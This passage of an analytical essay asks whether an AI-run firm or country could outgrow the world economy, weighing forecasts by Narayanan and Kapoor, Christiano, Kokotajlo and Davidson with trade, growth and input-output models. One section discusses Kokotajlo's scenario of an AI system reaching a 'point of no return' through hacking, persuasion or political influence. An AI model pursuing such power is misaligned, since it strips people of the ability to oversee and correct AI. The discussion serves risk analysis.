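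Such a group would also have to pay for what it buys from outside. Suppose AI-run firms spend $40 of every $100 on chips, electricity and other outside goods. They must earn that $40 by selling to outsiders or borrow any shortfall from investors. Without such loans, if the group grows tenfold, its outside sales must also grow tenfold, so slow human buyers would again limit its growth. The group could avoid this limit only by producing more of what it needs itself, which would require mines, factories and robots as well as software.

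### How far history is a guide

Drawing on the history of technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because they expect delays at each of four stages: the invention of a method, its development into products, its adoption by individuals, and the changes that organisations and laws must make. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that society's transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve.

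AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay between AI being able to do work and being used to do it. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is too large to take literally, since forecasts for the same event shifted by 10 to 15 years depending on how the survey phrased the question.

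History best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument where customers must rebuild how they work, as factories did for the electric motor. It is a weaker guide to an enterprise's sales, because a product can earn a great deal long before its customers have finished adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of ChatGPT's growth is also less convincing now. They wrote in 2025 that it had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its launch boom, but the first figure is an estimate of monthly users and the second is a count of weekly users. ChatGPT then grew to 1.2 billion weekly users. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, though they don't expect this to remove the outside bottlenecks.

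Paul Christiano, who defines gradual progress by the growth of world output, also expects continuity, but at a much faster pace. He argues that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it will at first make progress about as fast as people did, because if it could go much faster, it would have taken over earlier. On this view, the leading system has competitors that are only slightly worse and can trade with everyone else.

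Trade makes it hard for anyone to keep outgrowing the rest of the world, because both sides gain from it. Let s be an enterprise's share of world output and a its share of the gains from trade with everyone else. If trade adds a fraction G to world output in a year, the growth rates are

Enterprise: aG/s

Everyone else: (1 − a)G/(1 − s)

The enterprise grows faster than the economy only while its share of the economy, s, is smaller than its share of the gains, a, so s rises towards a and then levels off. If the enterprise kept half of the gains, it could grow extremely fast while it was small but would never exceed half of the world economy. If it kept only 2.2% of the gains, the share that Nordhaus estimated for past innovators, it would level off at 2.2% of world output, which is still more than any company has today.

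This simple model assumes that all growth comes from trade with the enterprise. It relies on a historical pattern in which poorer countries grow quickly by trading with richer ones and slow down as they catch up. The pattern is a good reason to doubt that a company could outgrow the world just by being efficient, but an enterprise that alone controlled the best AI could still demand nearly all the gains from trade, and *a* would then be close to 1.

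Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks we should watch for the point of no return rather than for growth in output. After that point, people will have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. An AI system could cause this through hacking, persuasion or political influence, years before its products have spread widely enough to raise world output. He compares this to European expansion. By his account, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output began to grow much faster only in the nineteenth century.

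Kokotajlo is right that output is a poor measure of power, and the East India Company's rapid takeover of Bengal fits his argument. But the Company took Bengal by force, so the comparison is weak evidence about how fast an enterprise could gain power by selling things. Christiano still expects output to accelerate first. According to Kokotajlo, one of Christiano's reasons is that developers can create and deploy AI products much faster than past products, so earlier systems would have time to affect the economy before much better ones arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI's abilities were remarkably accurate but his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, which they say he has conceded. They are his intellectual opponents, but the contrast fits their view that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress.

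Tom Davidson of Forethought rejects historical growth rates more directly. World output has recently doubled about every 30 years, partly because people can't build more workers in a factory. If AI and robots could do all work, output could buy more labour, which would produce more output. He represents this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate rises with its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

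Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets the speed. Suppose one country has 60% of world output, the rest of the world has 40%, and the two don't trade. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the rest of the world has grown 2.5-fold and the leader's share is 86%. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, its share would have stayed at 60%.

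The argument holds only if the leader has more than half of world output, because otherwise smaller countries could trade with each other and form the larger economy. Davidson considers imitation the most serious objection. AI companies would earn most by helping workers and factories all over the world, so an American AI might show a German manufacturer how to build better robots. Germany would then have the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. He thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A company might find this easier than a country would, since it could coordinate its own sales, but it would have to refuse profitable business.

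Davidson's rejection of past growth rates is reasonable if machines can replace all human labour, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. But past rates can still show how quickly competitors copy technology, and he uses the fast catch-up of Japan and China this way.

### The fastest possible industrial expansion

Estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow start from how long machines would take to build more machines. 80,000 Hours cites a model from Epoch AI in which a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 raises economic growth to 30% a year, doubling the economy every 2.6 years. Davidson estimates that physical capital could double in about one year.

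Government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, allow a more detailed calculation. Suppose that robots and AI do all the work, technology otherwise stays the same, and all output goes into expanding production. If every industry grows at the same rate, g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists each industry's output. Per dollar of output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment it needs. The output left after replacing materials and equipment can go into new capacity. Only one value of g lets every industry grow at the same rate with positive output, and that value is the economy's maximum sustainable growth rate.

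With American data and allowances for poorer ores, cleaner electricity and construction delays, this method gives a doubling time of about 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week factories run. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time is roughly one to two years. Moving to such an economy would take several years, because the United States now has too many service businesses and too few mines and machinery factories for the fastest expansion.

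These estimates are based on present-day figures for how much steel, machinery and electricity are needed for production, rather than on historical growth rates. This is a sound way to estimate a physical limit, and better technology could raise that limit. It is much less certain that anyone will reach it, because the calculation assumes that robots can already do every physical job and leaves out permits, political opposition and what people would want to buy.

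Anthropic has recently grown much faster than doubling every year. An AI company can do this while it is small because others have already built the capacity to supply the computing it rents and the electricity it buys. Once it needed a large share of the world's industrial output, its growth would depend on how fast new capacity could be built.

Davidson calculated how fast a single company's physical capital would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world's, which is about $400 trillion. If the company had $1 trillion and expected to keep its monopoly on advanced AI for another nine months, its capital would have to double every month. If its capital doubled every year, overtaking the rest of the world would take nearly nine years, even if no one else built anything. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely soon after AI could do all human work. He later judged it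 more plausible if AI systems had first rapidly improved their own software, because they could then invent much faster ways of producing machines.
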